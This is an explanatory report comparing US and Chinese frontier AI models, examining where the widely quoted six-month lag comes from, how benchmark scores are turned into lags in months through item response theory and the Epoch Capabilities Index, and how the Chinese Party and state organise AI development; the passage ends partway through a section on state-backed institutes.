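# China's state-coordinated AI development and the size of the US–China capability gap

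## What is being compared, and where the six-month figure comes from

Most of the companies that build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models are in the United States or China. The American companies are ahead, and the usual estimate of their lead is "about six months". People cite that figure in arguments about chip exports, safety rules, and whether an American laboratory could risk slowing down. Observers also disagree about whether Chinese AI is a national project under state direction or a group of rival firms that the state funds, regulates and sometimes pushes.

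In this field, a model usually means a large language model, a program that a company trains on enormous amounts of text until it can answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks by itself. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model.

### The companies and their models

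Three American developers lead the field. Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, and Google makes Gemini through its laboratory Google DeepMind. As of early December 2026, their strongest public models are Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

On the Chinese side, five developers come up most often. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest Chinese model that anyone can download. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, when its cheap R1 model upset stock markets around the world. It fully released its large V4-Pro model on 13 August 2026, according to its running release list (DeepSeek, 2025). Its later releases belong to the lighter "Flash" line. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026), the company promoted the October update for its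 speed and shorter answers as well as its better scores.

Z.ai is the international brand of Zhipu, according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026). Zhipu released its newest model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November as part of a paid subscription for programmers. It had published no test results for the model by then, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026), so nobody outside the company could yet say how it compared with other models. The internet group Alibaba makes Qwen and launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, makes the Doubao Seed models and released version 2.1 in June. 杨 (2026), in the headline of *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布*, puts that version level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three areas, but the comparison dates from launch day and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.5.

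These companies release models as either open-weight or closed. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model. A closed model stays on computers belonging to its developer or the developer's partners, and customers pay to send it requests. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open weights from open source, which would also include the training data and code. Few developers release all of that. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its data.

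An estimate of how far open models trail closed ones, such as Mozilla's figure of about four months, is not an estimate of how far China trails the United States. Chinese models and open-weight models overlap a good deal, but they are not the same group, although many comparisons treat them as one without comment. Alibaba has not released the weights of Qwen4-Max, and the American company Amazon released an open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December. A company that has released open weights can also decide to keep later models closed. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reported on 4 December that DeepSeek had just published conditions for its future releases, including restrictions on opening the weights of its most capable models.

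### A score gap is not a lag

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring models. Two well-known examples are GPQA, which consists of graduate-level questions that are hard to answer with a web search, and MMLU, which covers a wide range of subjects. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) reports scores for two rival models from the winter of 2024–25, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. On GPQA, o1 scored 75.7 per cent and R1 71.5. On MMLU, o1 scored 91.8 and R1 90.8.

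A score gap is the difference between two models' results on the same test. For these two models, it was 4.2 points on one test and one point on the other. Neither number measures time, because gaining one point may take a week's work or a year's, depending on how hard the remaining questions are.

A lag is the time between an American model reaching some level of ability and a Chinese model matching it. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives a recent example of both a lag and a score gap in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). As of 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a gap of 31 points, on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis maintains for comparing models over time. To find the lag, Raschka identified the first closed model that had matched Kimi's score, Claude Fable 5.1, and counted the days from its release to 4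 November, when Moonshot published Kimi's weights. The lag was 64 days, or about two months.

Raschka gives a second figure, 93 days, for the same pair. It counts the days from the closed model's release to 3 December, a month after Kimi's weights came out, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Both figures are correct and either could appear in a headline, but the lag as defined above is 64 days. Amazon's Ergo came out 175 days after the first closed model to match it, so the best American open-weight model was further behind the American leaders than the best Chinese one was.

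The capability frontier is the best measured performance of any model, from one country or from the whole world, at a given date. It moves whenever a company releases a better model. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) recounts that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's list in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September. Kimi fell because of a run of new American models, not because its own performance declined. Laboratories may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, as Raschka points out, and no public index can include those.

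### How six months became the usual answer

An early estimate with a method behind it came from Insikt Group, the research arm of the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future. On 8 May 2025 it put Chinese models "three to six months" behind American ones. Its main evidence came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers to the same question. The site converts the votes into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Insikt Group compared the top American and Chinese ratings for each month to calculate how much earlier an American model had reached the Chinese level. From January 2024 onward, the gap ranged from three to six months, with occasional dips below three.

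That does measure a lag, but only in how much visitors to one website liked the models' chat replies, which is weak evidence about other abilities, such as finding flaws in software. The dates are also uncertain. Recorded Future says R1 cut the lag to under three months in January 2025 because it matched o1, "initially released in September 2024", but September to January is four months. A table elsewhere in the same document dates o1 to 17 December and puts R1 only 34 days behind it. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September and the finished model in December, so the lag is more than four months if counted from the preview and about one month if counted from the finished model. Raschka, using a different index, puts R1's lag at 130 days.

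The analysts also listed "industry expert assessments" among their grounds, so the estimate rested in part on opinions already in circulation. A seller of threat intelligence has some reason to find a threat, and the analysts did urge Western companies to guard their models against copying. But their main forecast, that China was unlikely to overtake the United States for any sustained period by 2030, was fairly reassuring for Washington.

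A month later, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, gave the same range at an Amazon Web Services conference in Washington. He said China was not years behind in AI: "Maybe they're 3–6 months." Reuters' *China nearly on par with US in AI, Trump official warns* does not mention any test or pair of models behind the remark. It is unclear whether Sacks got the number from Recorded Future. He used it to warn that too much regulation at home could let China catch up or pull ahead. According to a Business Insider headline of 19 June 2025, he also used the short lead to argue against strict export controls.

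Trump described the lead differently from Sacks, saying three times in nine days in January 2026 that the United States was leading China "by a lot" or "by a tremendous amount". Tuquero (2026) documents these statements in *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI*, for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. When Sacks was asked about the race at the World Economic Forum in Davos that month, he said American models and chips were better, but he gave no figure for the lead in the answer Tuquero quotes.

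Jensen Huang's contribution was a figure of speech. On a podcast in September 2025 the chief executive of Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI developers want, said that China was "nanoseconds" behind. Nobody could check that against a benchmark, and as Tuquero reports it the remark was about China and not about any Chinese model. Huang also had more at stake commercially than anyone else in this list. American law barred Nvidia from selling its most powerful chips to China, and if China is almost level anyway, the ban looks like lost sales for nothing. (The opposite conclusion is available from the same premise. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told Tuquero that export controls were the only lever Washington had for slowing China down, which makes them more precious if the lead is short.)

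The plain "six months" figure came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in a Bloomberg interview on 20 January 2026. He was speaking of models. His laboratory is one of those at the American frontier, and he can compare Chinese releases with Google models that the public has not seen, so he is better informed than most people who quote the number. But he also competes with the companies he was assessing, and his estimate is one expert's judgement, without a method that others can repeat.

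In September 2026, Kai-Fu Lee also put the lag at six months. Lee invests in Chinese AI and founded 01.AI, whose Yi model is one of the examples in Recorded Future's analysis, so this estimate came from the Chinese side of the industry. His remark and Hassabis's are not evidence for each other, because they were made eight months apart and the models changed in between. When Hassabis spoke, DeepSeek's newest release was V3.2, from December 2025. By September 2026, V4-Pro was out, Moonshot and Z.ai had new flagships, and the American companies had newer models too. The two men could both be right if the lag stayed the same while both countries' models improved.

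Tuquero's article mixes different kinds of claims about the gap. It groups statements by Sacks, Huang and Hassabis as "similar assessments", alongside an estimate from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace that a Chinese company matches the best new American model after roughly six to 18 months. The headline reduces all of this to a lead of "a few months". The article also repeats a measured average of seven months, which it attributes to "one research institute" in the text, naming the research group Epoch AI only in the list of sources. *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026) had used the same average in TIME the day before. Readers that week saw several figures near six months and could reasonably have assumed that several people had measured the same thing.

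The sources for the six-month figure do not agree on the size of the lag. Six months is the top of the range for Recorded Future and Sacks, the single estimate for Hassabis and Lee, and the bottom of the range for Sheehan. Quoting it as the consensus hides their disagreement about whether the true lag is likely to be shorter or longer. Recorded Future also thought in May 2025 that its estimated lag of three to six months was shrinking. If that was right, a six-month lag in September 2026 means either that the lag had grown again or that people were measuring something else. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has since estimated eight months.

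The first question is how long the lag is, for which models and on which tests, and in particular whether it is longer than six months. The second is how concentrated China's effort is. Reuters attributes the country's rapid progress to "state-led initiatives", while Recorded Future notes that the companies behind the leading Chinese models are mostly private. The degree of concentration affects what the lag means, because every figure above compares the best model of a single Chinese company with the best American one. If Beijing could pool those companies' chips and researchers, the lag of the best single firm might be a poor guide to what the country could do.

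## How a lag in months is calculated from test results

To calculate a lag, analysts choose models and benchmarks, combine the scores into one scale of ability, and identify the leading model in each country at each date. Then they measure how long China took to produce a model at a level that an American model had already reached. The choices made at each step can change the result by a month or more. CAISI and Epoch AI have both published enough detail for outsiders to follow most of their calculations.

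### Choosing the models and the tests

A country's lag is the lag of its best model, so the estimate depends on which models analysts test. In April 2026 CAISI evaluated the newly released version of DeepSeek V4 Pro and called it the most capable Chinese model it had tested. But Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scored higher on Epoch's scale. V4 Pro came out eight and a half months after the first American model that scored at least as high on that scale. For K2.6 the gap was five months. Testing only V4 Pro would therefore have overstated China's lag by three and a half months.

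The choice of tests matters as much. CAISI's chart from May 2026 combines 16 benchmarks from five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from July, uses 15 benchmarks, none of which tests abstract reasoning. The two charts look alike but don't measure quite the same thing. The July assessment puts GLM-5.2 level with a six-month-old American model overall and, on a separate cybersecurity scale, with a four-month-old one.

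The calculated lag also depends on whether developers could have seen the test questions. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open-weight models 8–10 months behind closed ones on private tests and 4–6 months behind on public ones.

### Putting every test on one scale

A raw average of scores would be a poor measure of ability. Some tests are much harder than others, and older models never took the newer tests. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for human exams, deals with both problems by estimating the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the questions together. CAISI treats each model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question, and uses the simplest version of the theory:

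p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a given model solves a given task, θ (theta) is the model's ability and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The function σ (sigma) turns any number into a probability by the rule σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of solving it. The chance rises to 73 per cent if the model's ability is one unit above the difficulty, and to 88 per cent if it is two units above.

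A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit a large table of which models solved which tasks. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves hard tasks gets a high ability. The scale's zero point is arbitrary because the formula uses only the difference between θ and δ, so adding the same number to every ability and difficulty doesn't change its result.

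The method also works when some test results are missing. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the tasks in one cybersecurity benchmark and used the fitted model to estimate V4 Pro's score on the whole set.

CAISI then weights the results so that each benchmark counts equally within its domain and each of the five domains counts equally in the total. Without the weights, a software benchmark with 489 problems would count about 16 times as much as a mathematics benchmark with 30. But equal weighting is also a judgement about what matters. In CAISI's table of results for May, abstract reasoning has one test and mathematics has three, so a bad result on the abstract reasoning test would count against a country more than a bad result on any one of the mathematics tests.

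### What a difference of 460 points means

CAISI rates models' abilities in points, much like chess ratings. In May 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 1260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800. According to CAISI's July assessment, a 400-point difference means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 90 per cent chance is odds of 9 to 1.) The 460-point difference between the two models therefore means that GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's (10 to the power of 460/400).

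If GPT-5.5 solves a task 90 per cent of the time, its odds of success are 9 to 1. V4 Pro's odds are one-fourteenth of that, or about 0.64 to 1, which is a 39 per cent chance of success. Under this statistical model, the ratio of 14 to 1 between their odds is the same for every task, whatever its difficulty. CAISI gives each score a margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the ratio could be from about 11 to 18.

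The same difference in ability looks very different in percentage points, depending on how hard the task is:

| GPT-5.5 solves | V4 Pro solves | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.6% | 43.4 points |
| 90% | 38.9% | 51.1 points |
| 99% | 87.5% | 11.5 points |
| 99.9% | 98.6% | 1.3 points |

CAISI's results show this pattern. The two models scored 78 and 44 per cent on a private software test, but both scored 96 per cent on one of the mathematics competitions. On another, which had 30 problems, they scored 100 and 97 per cent, a difference of about one problem.

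### Why a percentage gap does not convert into months

News reports often describe the gap as a percentage. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead as of March and said the gap had "effectively closed", according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put China 9 per cent behind in May 2026 and 6 per cent behind in June. The figure had averaged 10 to 15 per cent over the previous 12 months, according to TNW's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. By October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, Bloomberg's figure was about 3 per cent.

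Converting these figures into months requires knowing how hard the tests were. For example, if 2.7 per cent means 2.7 percentage points on some test, and the American model scores 50 per cent and the Chinese one 47.3, the difference in ability is about 19 points on CAISI's scale. If they score 99 and 96.3 per cent, the difference is about 232 points, roughly 12 times as much.

The problem gets worse as models approach full marks. Suppose two countries improve at the same speed, moving from the second row of the table above to the last. The American model's score rises from 90 to 99.9 per cent, the Chinese model follows at a constant distance in ability, and the score gap falls from 51 points to about one. The score gap shrinks at every stage, even though China's lag in months stays the same. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to reach the point where models are close to full marks within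 one to three years. By then, benchmarks are also less useful for judging which model is better. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) explains that questions that nearly every model solves, or nearly none, do little to separate them.

The fall in Bloomberg Intelligence's figure may be at least partly real, since Epoch's data, discussed below, also show China catching up between March and July 2026. But neither TNW nor China Daily gives the formula or the full list of tests behind the percentage, so readers can't tell how much. China Daily also quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who puts the lag at two to three months, but this is a separate opinion that nobody in the article derives from the 3 per cent.

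Percentages of a combined index are no better, because the zero point is arbitrary. V4 Pro's 800 points are 37 per cent below GPT-5.5's 1,260. If CAISI added 1,000 points to every model's score, V4 Pro would be only 20 per cent below, even though the odds on every task would be the same. On Epoch's scale, GPT-4, from March 2023, is only 16 per cent below GPT-5, from August 2025, although few people who used both would call the difference small.

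### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single scale of model ability. It combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. The formula resembles CAISI's but has one more term. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, it reads:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

The left side is the score of model m on benchmark b, C_m is the model's capability, and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50 per cent. The slope α_b reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are about equally hard, the slope is steep and scores rise quickly once models reach that level, but scores rise slowly if the tasks range from easy to very hard.

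Epoch AI's formula uses a model's overall score on each benchmark, rather than its result on each task as CAISI's does, so it can use published results without knowing which questions a model got right. It can also compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests. Real scores never fit the curve exactly, so Epoch AI estimates the noise in each benchmark separately.

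In the last step, Epoch sets the scale's units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These two numbers are arbitrary, and the scale has no maximum. Epoch notes that when the index launched, 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. METR is a group that tests AI models, and its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete about half the time.

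### Epoch's estimate of the lag, and how easily it moves

Epoch first lists every model that had the highest score in its country when it came out. It drops the first model from each country, because probably neither was at the true frontier. Then, for each day, it takes the best Chinese score so far and finds the last date when the best American score was no higher. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal.

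With data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. The maximum dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Because the seven-month figure is an average over days, it includes the waiting time between Chinese releases. This makes it more comparable to Raschka's 93-day figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro than to his 64-day one.

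The lag can depend heavily on which American model is used for comparison, as Epoch's own table shows. On 16 April 2025, OpenAI released o4-mini, which scored 144.92, and o3, which scored 146.76. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking passed o4-mini on 25 July with 145.26, a lag of just over three months. But no Chinese model had reached o3 by 1 December, seven and a half months after its release, when DeepSeek-V3.2 came out with a score of 144.60. The lag is therefore more than twice as long when measured against o3, even though o3 scored only 1.84 points higher than o4-mini, which is about seven weeks of progress at the recent American pace.

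The margins of error are wider than that. Epoch's range is 141.9 to 148.4 for the Qwen model and 142.5 to 147.0 for o4-mini. It is 141.0 to 147.2 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 144.5 to 148.8 for o3. The ranges overlap in both pairs, so neither result is certain.

The first result no longer holds. Epoch AI refits the whole index as new models and benchmarks come in, which changes the scores of old models too. In the version of 1 September 2026, the Qwen model scores 144.77 and o4-mini scores 146.40, so Qwen never caught up with it. The date when China reached o3 now depends on Epoch's one-point allowance. Kimi K2 Thinking matched o3 within that allowance in November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months, but the first Chinese model to pass o3 without it was Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, a lag of more than nine months.

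In a 2026 update, Epoch AI reported an average lag of four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026. The update compares open-weight models with closed ones, not China with the United States, but the two comparisons are close because the best open-weight models on the index in that period were Chinese.

Epoch calculated that figure by resampling its benchmark scores many times and recalculating the index each time. It counted the open model as having caught up if that model beat the closed one in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. This handles uncertainty better than checking whether two error ranges overlap, because it compares both models within the same recalculation. But the test is lenient towards the model that is behind. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag grew from four months to six.

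The average score gap in the same period was 8 points. Epoch compares this with the score difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released eight and a half months apart. At the recent American pace, an 8-point gain takes nearly seven months. The same data can therefore support a lag estimate of four, six or seven months.

### Matching models or fitting lines

There are two ways to measure the lag. One is to match individual models, as Raschka did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The other is to draw a straight line through the scores of the leading American models and find the date when the line reached the Chinese model's score.

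Both methods can be applied to Epoch's September table, which lists six models that set a new Chinese record in 2026. The lags below are calculated from Epoch's scores and its fitted American trend, and are not estimates published by Epoch.

| Chinese model | Release in 2026 | ECI | First American model at least as good | Lag by matching (months) | Lag by trend line (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
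| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January | 148.22 | GPT-5 | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 31 March | 149.37 | GPT-5 | 7.8 | 8.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April | 150.85 | Gemini 3 Pro | 4.6 | 7.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.00 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May | 153.55 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 157.33 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 | 5.1 |

Matching and the trend line use the same scores, but matching gives an average lag of about five and a half months and the trend line gives seven, so the choice of method determines whether the estimated lag exceeds six months.

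The trend line gives the longer lag every time because it reaches most scores before any released model does. The American frontier rises in steps, jumping when a company releases a better model and staying flat until the next one. The trend line, which is drawn through the record-setting models, keeps climbing during the flat stretches. For example, it passed Kimi K2.6's score at the end of August 2025. The best American model in October was still slightly below that score, and Gemini 3 Pro passed it by two points in November.

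Matching fits this report's definition of a lag because it compares models that people could use. It also needs only the order of the models and their release dates, so it doesn't matter whether a point means the same at the top of the scale as at the bottom. But a single release can change the result a lot. Qwen 3.6 Plus missed GPT-5's score by less than a point, and its lag was nearly eight months. GLM-5.1, released a week later, scored a point and a half more, and its lag was under five months.

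A trend line is steadier because it uses many models. But it assumes that progress is linear and that the points are evenly spaced, and the pace has changed before. Epoch finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. A gap of 7 points is therefore six months at the newer pace and 14 months at the older one.

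A trend line can also rise while the best actual score stays the same. No American model in Epoch's table beat Claude Fable 5's June score before 1 September, but the line rose another three points in that time.

CAISI fits a straight line to each country's frontier models, starting at OpenAI's o1. A model counts as frontier if it is more capable than every earlier model from the same country. A band around each line shows which other straight lines would fit the data. The lag between the two lines is the same at every capability level only if they are parallel, so CAISI's May 2026 estimate of eight months summarizes a period as well as assessing V4 Pro. In its July assessment, CAISI gave no lag in months and instead named the American model that GLM-5.2 resembled.

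Both methods rely on scores that are uncertain. Epoch's 90 per cent range for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. With either method, the lag would be about seven months at the bottom of that range and about three at the top. These estimates treat the American scores as exact, so the full uncertainty is larger.

### Whether item response theory can be trusted here

Human exams usually have many more people than questions, whereas AI testing has thousands of questions and only a few dozen models. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether the method still works under these conditions.

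The researchers generated artificial test results from realistic question difficulties and model abilities, taken from six widely used benchmarks. Because they had set the abilities themselves, they could check how accurate the estimates were. They did this under 18,000 combinations of conditions, with three versions of item response theory (IRT) and four estimation tools. The traditional tools sometimes failed entirely on large benchmarks. The faster ones could produce unreliable rankings when there were few models, or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. Abilities often don't follow one, because companies release AI models in clusters of similar ability.

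Two other papers report similar problems. In simulations for *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026), one standard program returned no result with 2,000 or more questions, and a faster one was substantially less accurate than the alternatives. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that estimates of question difficulty based on tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than those based on exams taken by large numbers of people.

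The warning is relevant to CAISI's scale, which is based on 35 models. It is hard to say how much the problem affects the scale, because CAISI hasn't named the estimation tool it uses. In May it promised a fuller account of its method. CAISI also chose the simplest formula, which helps because it requires estimating only one number for each task.

The simple formula assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tested that assumption on eight safety benchmarks and rejected it on all of them. The sharpest questions in each benchmark were roughly ten times as sharp as the least sharp. Those benchmarks measure safety rather than capability, but it would be surprising if capability tests were perfectly uniform. If they are not, the ratio of 14 to 1 between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro is only a typical value. It would be about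 200 to 1 on a task twice as sharp as the average, and less than 4 to 1 on a task half as sharp.

*Position* (2025) points out that when the sharpness is allowed to vary, two models with the same number of correct answers can receive different abilities, depending on which questions they got right. That may be reasonable, but it means that "ability" is no longer the same as accuracy, and readers of a chart are unlikely to know this.

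The shortage of models affects the ECI less. According to *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), the index estimates the difficulty of 41 benchmarks instead of thousands of questions, and draws on about 165 models. The study uses the index to measure how outdated the models in academic papers are, and reports the distance in points rather than months.

Both scales share a more basic assumption that one number can describe a model's ability. The Rosetta Stone paper says this is false but assumes it for simplicity. The assumption could matter a good deal when comparing countries. If Chinese companies concentrate on programming and mathematics while American ones also improve at other things, the combined lag will depend on how many tests of each kind the index contains.

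## How the Chinese state organises AI development

Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai developed the six record-setting Chinese models in the last table. None came from a ministry or a state laboratory. But the companies work alongside state research institutes and public computing centres, under plans that the Communist Party and the government write. State control varies widely. Regulators can keep a chatbot off the market, and the Party and government appoint the heads of the state telecoms companies that build data centres. To influence what private laboratories research, officials rely mostly on money and persuasion.

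### From the Party leadership to the ministries

The Party leadership sets the general direction. The Politburo, about two dozen senior officials under Xi Jinping, held a study session on AI in October 2018 and another in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1. At the second, Xi called for advances in basic theory and for AI hardware and software that China controls itself (Johnson, 2025, *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*). Study sessions don't allocate funding, but ministries act on them. In June 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) met to study Xi's latest instructions and told its units to plan for both general-purpose and industry-specific models.

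In March 2023 the Party set up the Central Science and Technology Commission to oversee the drive for self-reliance. The Party's reform plan that year made the commission responsible for choosing major research projects and deciding the layout of national laboratories, and made the Ministry of Science and Technology its office. The public didn't learn who ran the commission until 2024, when the state news agency Xinhua named Ding Xuexiang, according to the South China Morning Post's *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology*. Ding is also a vice-premier and ranks sixth on the Politburo Standing Committee, China's top governing body, according to The Wire China. The commission works largely out of sight, so outsiders mostly have to infer its decisions from what ministries do afterwards.

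The State Council, China's cabinet, turns Party priorities into government policy. *国务院常务会议解读｜国务院常务会议部署人工智能发展有关工作* (魏, 2026) covers the Council's meeting of 29 June 2026. Ministers called for faster construction of very large AI computing clusters, a better supply of data, money and skilled people, and support for companies that do basic research. They also asked for a safety regime that sorts AI systems by type and level of risk.

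Four ministry-level bodies do most of the work below that:

- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the planning ministry. It coordinates the national "AI+" programme and checks provincial development plans against the national one. In March 2025 it also announced a guidance fund of 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion), meaning state capital that should draw in private investors. The fund is not for AI alone.
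- MIIT looks after AI in manufacturing, along with telecoms and the electronics industry. It decides which industrial uses to promote and organises much of the work on technical standards.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology organises state research programmes and has backed several of the institutes described below.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, decides on what terms companies may offer AI services to the public.

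The lead has moved between these bodies. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, trace it from the science ministry, which coordinated the 2017 plan, to the CAC during the crackdown on technology companies in 2020–22. The NDRC gained influence after ChatGPT showed Chinese leaders how far behind they were. Singer and Sheehan think Beijing follows a cycle, loosening its rules when it feels technologically weak and tightening them when it feels strong. A handful of periods in eight years is thin evidence for a cycle, and they say that 2025 didn't fit, because confidence in Chinese AI rose while the economy struggled. But the changes in which body leads are well documented, and they are a reason to be wary of any fixed chart of who decides what.

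### The plans and their targets

The State Council issued China's first national AI plan, the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, on 20 July 2017 (translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017). The plan set goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030, including world leadership by 2030. By then, the core AI industry was to exceed 1 trillion yuan and related industries 10 trillion. The core industry passed 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to 魏, which meets the goal five years early if officials still define the industry the same way. The Strategist's *China's plan to scale its way to AI dominance* (2026) reported that the head of the NDRC repeated the 2030 target of over 10 trillion yuan for AI-related industries in March 2026.

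The 2017 plan worked largely by redirecting existing money. Government venture capital funds had existed since 2005, and officials created an average of 238 new ones a year between 2013 and 2018. Singer and Sheehan argue that the plan's contribution was to direct these funds to AI, including in inland provinces where private investors rarely invested. China's share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017, ahead of America's 38 per cent. The plan can't account for all of that rise, because it came out halfway through 2017 and private investors, some of them foreign, also invested substantial sums.

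The State Council's "AI+" opinions of August 2025, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), cover the use of AI in six fields, from science and industry to public administration and foreign cooperation. "Opinions" are a standard type of Chinese policy document used to instruct lower levels of government. The "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) should exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The text doesn't define the penetration rate, and its examples of smart devices include phones, cars and home appliances. China could therefore reach 70 per cent without any improvement in its best models.

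Ministries then write their own versions for their own sectors. The NDRC's *Promoting the High-Quality Development of "Artificial Intelligence+" Energy* (2025), which it issued with the energy regulator, is one of these. CSET's translation of the *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026) is another, and it cites the State Council's opinions in its first sentence as part of its authority. (CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University.)

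The most detailed version concerns manufacturing. Eight government bodies put their names to MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), which dates from 25 December 2025 and appeared online on 7 January. Its targets for 2027 include:

- three to five general-purpose models in deep use in manufacturing
- 1,000 high-level industrial agents
- 100 high-quality industrial datasets
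- 500 typical applications in wide use
- two or three companies with global influence over the rest of the industry
- 1,000 companies that others can take as a benchmark

Officials can count all of these, which makes them convenient for reporting upwards. None is a score that China's best model should reach.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the national legislature adopted in March 2026, brings these efforts together. AI appears in it 52 times, compared with six in the 2021 plan, according to Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026). EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, has a chapter on computing power, algorithms and data. The government promises better AI chips, more efficient ways to train models, a national register of data resources and a nationwide system for scheduling computing work. The plan offers only feasibility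 studies for very large AI computing clusters, but by the end of June the State Council was talking about building them faster.

Analysts disagree about how much China's leaders care about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks. Johnson argues that AGI has become a central goal and that the Party sees frontier research and wide adoption as two halves of one strategy. Local policies are good evidence for this. Beijing's city government called in 2023 for "exploring new paths toward AGI", and Shanghai listed particular branches of AGI research in April 2025. But the "AI+" opinions never mention AGI, and Johnson reads them as a programme for it only by treating the smart devices and agents in the text as applied AGI.

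The five-year plan does mention "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". In the DigiChina forum, Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, interprets this as a sign that Beijing considers AGI worth researching but won't make its plans depend on it. She points out that the government's work report for 2026 left it out. Costigan's reading seems closer to the text of the national documents, while Johnson's fits the cities and some of the institutes better.

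### State laboratories and the "national team"

Accounts of Chinese AI repeatedly mention four state-backed institutes. One is the Institute of Automation (CASIA), part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's main state research organisation. CASIA builds its own large models and works with companies such as Huawei, the telecoms and chip manufacturer.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2018, is backed by the science ministry and the city government. In 2021 it presented Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, then one of the largest in the world. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua University professor who led the project, also co-founded Zhipu, which develops the GLM models. A state institute can therefore contribute to frontier AI through its people even when its own models are not among the leaders.

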